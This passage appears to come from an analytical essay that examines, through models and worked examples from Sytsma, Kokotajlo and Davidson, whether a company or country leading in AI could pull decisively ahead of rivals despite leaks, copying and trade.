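Here *μ* is how strongly a gap in income increases the gap in hardware, and *λh* is the rate at which the follower catches up in hardware. In one of his illustrations, *β* is 0.9, *μ* is 0.1 and *λh* is −0.2, so the left side is 0.09. The right side is 0.07 for a one-year half-life and 0.21 for a four-month half-life, so the lead again grows with the slower leak and shrinks with the faster one.

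### Four thousand simulated races

Because most of these values are unknown, Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges 4,000 times and simulated each race for 20 years. About a fifth of the races were of the kind in which the lead eventually fades. In just over half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's. Sytsma sorted these extreme cases by what drove them.

| What drove the 100-fold gap | Runs |
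|---|---|
| Technology lead that reinforces itself (*λx* above zero) | 1,942 |
| Income reinvested in hardware | 80 |
| Learning from deployment | 2 |

A positive *λx* means that better AI speeds up AI research enough to more than make up for leaks. An article summarising the report, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, puts the median time to the 100-fold gap at about 10 years in these runs and about 14.5 years in the others.

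In the remaining runs, more than a quarter of the total, the lead was growing but hadn't reached 100-fold by year 20. On average the leader's income was only about 1.3 times the follower's. A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but hardly changed how often the lead faded.

The totals reflect Sytsma's choice of ranges more than they reflect AI. He drew *λx* evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so in about five-eighths of the runs he assumed from the start that the technology lead would reinforce itself. Even his fastest leaks had a half-life of 2.3 years, so he never tried the half-lives of one year and of four months in the examples above. Leaks should have outweighed self-reinforcement in about 1,500 runs, and only 82 of those, or about 5%, ended in a 100-fold gap.

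The top of the range comes from a rough estimate of what would happen if only the leader automated AI research. Software progress is currently worth about a doubling of computing power every six months, which is 1.4 a year on the logarithmic scale. Sytsma supposes that automation would make this four times as fast, that half of the improvement would count towards the technology gap, and that a quarter of the extra speed would stay with the leader after others had copied the rest. This gives

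0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 ≈ 0.53

He cites evidence for the half but none for the quarter, the part that depends on leaks. He also seems to misapply the result. The calculation gives the amount the leader gains each year, which is what *φ* measures, but he uses it for *λx*, which multiplies the existing gap. A leak that grows with the gap can offset a constant gain, as in the first table, but it can't offset a positive *λx*, because Sytsma has already subtracted the leaks from it.

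Followers that are further behind might also copy faster, because they have more to copy. Sytsma expects this would make growing leads rarer and would eventually stop even those leads from growing, at some very large size.

He also tested what a follower could do once the leader's income was five times its own. A package of measures that included tight controls on advanced chips prevented the 100-fold gap in about two-thirds of the runs where leaks dominated, but in only 6% of those where the technology lead reinforced itself. A leader that relies on trade is vulnerable to this kind of response, but its rivals may agree on one too late for it to work.

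For selective secrecy, the model's most important omission is trade. Sytsma acknowledges that his economies don't trade goods and services with each other, and that he doesn't model how technology passes between them. A single number, *λx*, represents the combined effect of sales, investment and staff moves. He notes that if the leader exported AI-intensive products, the follower might have less reason to develop its own, so trade could even slow the follower down. The simulations therefore can't show whether a leader would lose its lead by trading.

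### A lead in years and a lead in ideas

Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that a lead of fixed length matters more when progress is faster. He claimed that several times in the last 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the world of thirty years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If AI makes progress ten to a hundred times as fast as it was in the Industrial Revolution, thirty years of change would take between about four months and three years. He thought a lead of that length would then be enough for a decisive strategic advantage.

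He didn't expect leaks to speed up nearly as much, because the people and institutions involved would still be human. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four years longer than the Americans to build a bomb. In this case, *φ* rises tenfold and the half-life stays the same, so the leader's advantage grows from 1.3-fold to 18-fold.

Kokotajlo imagined a one-year lead shrinking to six months partway through this period, and wrote that those six months would be like 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution. If progress were ten to a hundred times as fast as it was then, six months would be more like 5 to 50 years, and the low end of that range is well short of the thirty years his argument requires.

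Kokotajlo later added a note to the post saying that the argument contained a big mistake, which he explained in his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused a lead measured in secret ideas with a lead measured in time, and none of his critics had noticed.

In the earlier example from his model, the leader can use 110 ideas and the runner-up 106. If the runner-up gains four ideas a year, it will reach the leader's present position in a year. If faster research everywhere brings it forty ideas a year, it will get there in about five weeks, even though the leader hasn't lost any secrets.

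Kokotajlo compares the projects to two identical cars that enter a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. This represents the case where each project makes all its own discoveries. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from published work, it is as though a strong wind were pushing both cars equally. The distance between them then grows only slightly, and the second car ends up much less than three seconds behind.

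We can use Sytsma's equation to see how much this matters. Suppose published research adds 0.8 a year to both projects' technology, on the logarithmic scale, and secret research adds another 0.2 a year to the leader's. Suppose also that the half-life is one year and the gap has already stopped changing.

| What becomes ten times as fast | How many times better the leader's technology is | How long the follower needs to reach the leader's present level |
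|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.3 | 3.5 months |
| Published research | 1.3 | 13 days |
| Published and secret research | 18 | 3.5 months |
| Published research, secret research and copying | 1.3 | 11 days |

Kokotajlo's original argument works if the leader's secret research speeds up along with everyone else's research, but copying does not speed up. If only published research speeds up, the leader's technological lead doesn't grow, and its lead in time becomes much shorter.

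In this setup, the lead in years equals the share of the leader's progress that comes from its own secret research, divided by |*λx*|. With a share of a fifth and a one-year half-life, the lead is 0.2/0.69, or 0.29 years. The lead doesn't depend on the overall speed of progress, so a project that wants a longer one has to do a larger share of the research itself or leak less.

Kokotajlo's revised view also depends on the leader's share. He thinks that doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a transition lasting several years would probably be enough to give a single company a decisive strategic advantage. If everyone else published their results and the one-year half-life still applied, such a company would be about five months ahead. By his reckoning, that lead would be enough if progress were a hundred times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution. If progress were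 ten times as fast, the company would need a three-year lead, and keeping one would require a half-life of about seven years. His 30% figure is therefore much more convincing for a very fast transition than for a moderately fast one.

In the comments under the review, a reader suggested that the power to take over the world might depend on how far ahead a project is in ideas, rather than in time. Kokotajlo thought this might be right. It would save part of his original argument, but wouldn't help a leader if only published research sped up, because the leader's technology would still be just 1.3 times as good as the follower's. He still thought a decisive advantage was probably more likely with AI than in earlier periods, because leaks wouldn't keep up with the technology, but he was no longer sure this would outweigh the automatic shortening of leads.

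### When larger economies grow faster

In his essay for Forethought, Davidson describes a way to pull ahead without keeping secrets. Today an economy needs people to do much of its work, and it can't use its output to make more of them. Once AI and robots can do any job, it can use its output to build more AI and robots, which then produce more output. Davidson thinks this loop would make an economy grow faster as it gets larger, although he notes that most economists don't expect AI to accelerate growth very much.

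He illustrates this with the formula

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀/(1 − *kY*₀*t*)

where *Y*₀ is an economy's starting size, *t* is the time in years, and *k* is the same for everyone. An economy of size *Y* then grows at a rate of *kY* a year, so one that is twice as large grows twice as fast. If *k* is 0.001, two economies that start at 60 and 40 develop as follows.

| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio |
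|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 86 | 50 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 2.3 |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 6 |

The smaller economy follows the same path and stays just over eight years behind throughout, like the second car on the motorway. But by year 15 the larger one is growing so fast that eight years make a sixfold difference. (The formula can't hold for long. It makes the larger economy infinitely large before the end of year 17.)

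Davidson's first objection to his own argument is that countries trade. If two economies trade extensively, the growth of each depends on their combined size, so the larger trading bloc pulls ahead. If America, which produces about a quarter of the world's output, stopped trading while other countries traded with each other, it would fall further and further behind. A country can outgrow the rest of the world in this way only if it starts with more than half of world output, or joins a bloc that does.

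He thinks a country leading in AI might reach that position. Britain's share of world output grew about eightfold between 1500 and 1900. If America's output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, its share would rise from a quarter to about 70%. America and its main allies together already produce slightly more than half.

A country in that position could still suffer badly without foreign suppliers. Davidson supposes that a sudden break might cut everyone's output to a third. The leader would keep its share of world output, however, and if its economy doubled every year, it would recover the loss in about 19 months. It might not have to stop trading at all, because its partners would know that it could outgrow them alone and might accept terms that let it pull ahead. A single AI company produces far less than half of world output, so for now it would lose much more from a break than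 its suppliers would.

Davidson finds copying a more serious objection than trade, and thinks a leading country would need a large and well-coordinated effort to prevent it. We can add copying to the example above by supposing that the smaller economy also closes part of the gap each year, at a rate that would by itself halve the gap in five years. The larger economy's advantage then shrinks from 50% to about 25% over the first ten years, but grows again afterward because growth widens the gap faster than copying closes it. In year 15 the economies are at 600 and about 410, compared with 600 and 100 without copying. If copying by itself would halve the gap in one year, the economies would be almost exactly equal in year 15.

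The advantage begins to grow roughly when the economies double in less time than copying takes to halve the gap. If copying halves the gap every year, the economies would have to double more than once a year, and by then almost no gap would be left to widen. This calculation overstates how easily the follower can catch up, though, because a smaller economy can copy its rival's methods but has to build its own mines and power stations.

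### One company against $400 trillion

Davidson also asks whether one company could outgrow everyone else. He thinks it would need a monopoly on frontier AI. Even with one, it would own very few factories and machines, and it couldn't simply buy enough of them. Davidson puts the world's productive physical capital at about $400 trillion, roughly four times the world's annual output.

He generously supposes that the company acquires $1 trillion of this capital and has nine months left before a competitor matches its AI. If its machines can build more machines quickly enough to double their total value every month, it ends up with

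$1 trillion × 2⁹ = $512 trillion

which is more than everyone else has. The result depends heavily on the doubling time. At two months, the company would have only about $23 trillion at the end. When he wrote the essay, Davidson expected machines to take about a year to double soon after AI could do any job, which would give the company $1.7 trillion.

The calculation also holds the rest of the world's capital at $400 trillion. If that doubled during the nine months, perhaps with help from AI that the company was selling, $512 trillion would no longer be enough.

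Davidson later decided that the company's nine months should begin later than he had first assumed, after AI has finished the burst of rapid progress that comes from improving its own software. By then AI might be much better at designing machines that copy themselves. This made the scenario more plausible to him, but he still said in the comments that he would bet against it.

### Does AI speed up copying as much as invention?

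In the same comments, Kokotajlo doubted that copying could stop a leader growing that fast. People would still need months to buy a new product, take it apart, work out how its maker built it and change their own factories. If the leader was progressing a hundred times as fast as normal, the copy would probably be obsolete before anyone could sell it.

Suppose the leader releases a new generation of robots every two months, each 30% better than the last, and a follower needs six months to copy one. The follower is always three generations behind, so the leader's robots are about 2.2 times as good. If the leader starts releasing a generation every month and copying still takes six months, its robots will be nearly five times as good. But if AI also cuts the copying time to one month, the follower will be only one generation behind.

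Davidson saw no reason to expect AI to speed up invention more than copying. Someone who copies a product does much the same kind of work as its inventor, but starts with more clues. In a faster economy, new products would also reach other countries sooner.

Davidson and Kokotajlo turned out to disagree because Davidson had imagined similar AI systems on both sides, while Kokotajlo had imagined a leader with superhuman AI and followers without it. Kokotajlo accepted that copying might speed up almost as much as invention if everyone had equally good AI. But he expected a follower six months behind to have far worse AI, and he took his figures from AI 2027, a scenario he wrote with other forecasters. In his reading, the leader's AI would at one point speed up research about a hundred times as much as the AI the leader had six months earlier. Davidson agreed that this could make copying too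 slow. But the figures come from a scenario in which AI improves extremely fast, so they can't be evidence that it will.

Davidson pointed out that a follower might be able to rent the best AI if two leading projects were competing to sell it. Once AI stopped improving so quickly, the follower could also catch up in AI and copy the leader's machines during the slower work of building factories. Kokotajlo thought that by then the leader would control more than half of the useful economy or would have found a way to hold its rivals back.

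The answer may also depend on what the follower is copying. To reproduce a robot, a follower needs materials, tools and a production line, whereas distilling an AI model takes only access to the model and enough computing power. Software can already automate much of the distillation, so copying AI models may speed up more than copying the products that AI designs. Obsolete knowledge can also help the follower narrow the gap, since a research method that the leader abandoned six months ago may still be better than anything the follower has.

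Followers' average lag in early 2026 was no longer than it had been since 2023, so there is no sign yet that copying is falling behind. But this is little guide to a period in which AI does most of the research. The lead could grow then even if copying became much faster. In Sytsma's equation, if AI made the leader's discoveries a hundred times as fast and the follower's copying ten times as fast, the half-life of a lead could fall from one year to five weeks, but the leader's technology would still go from 1.3 times as good as the follower's to about 18 times as good.
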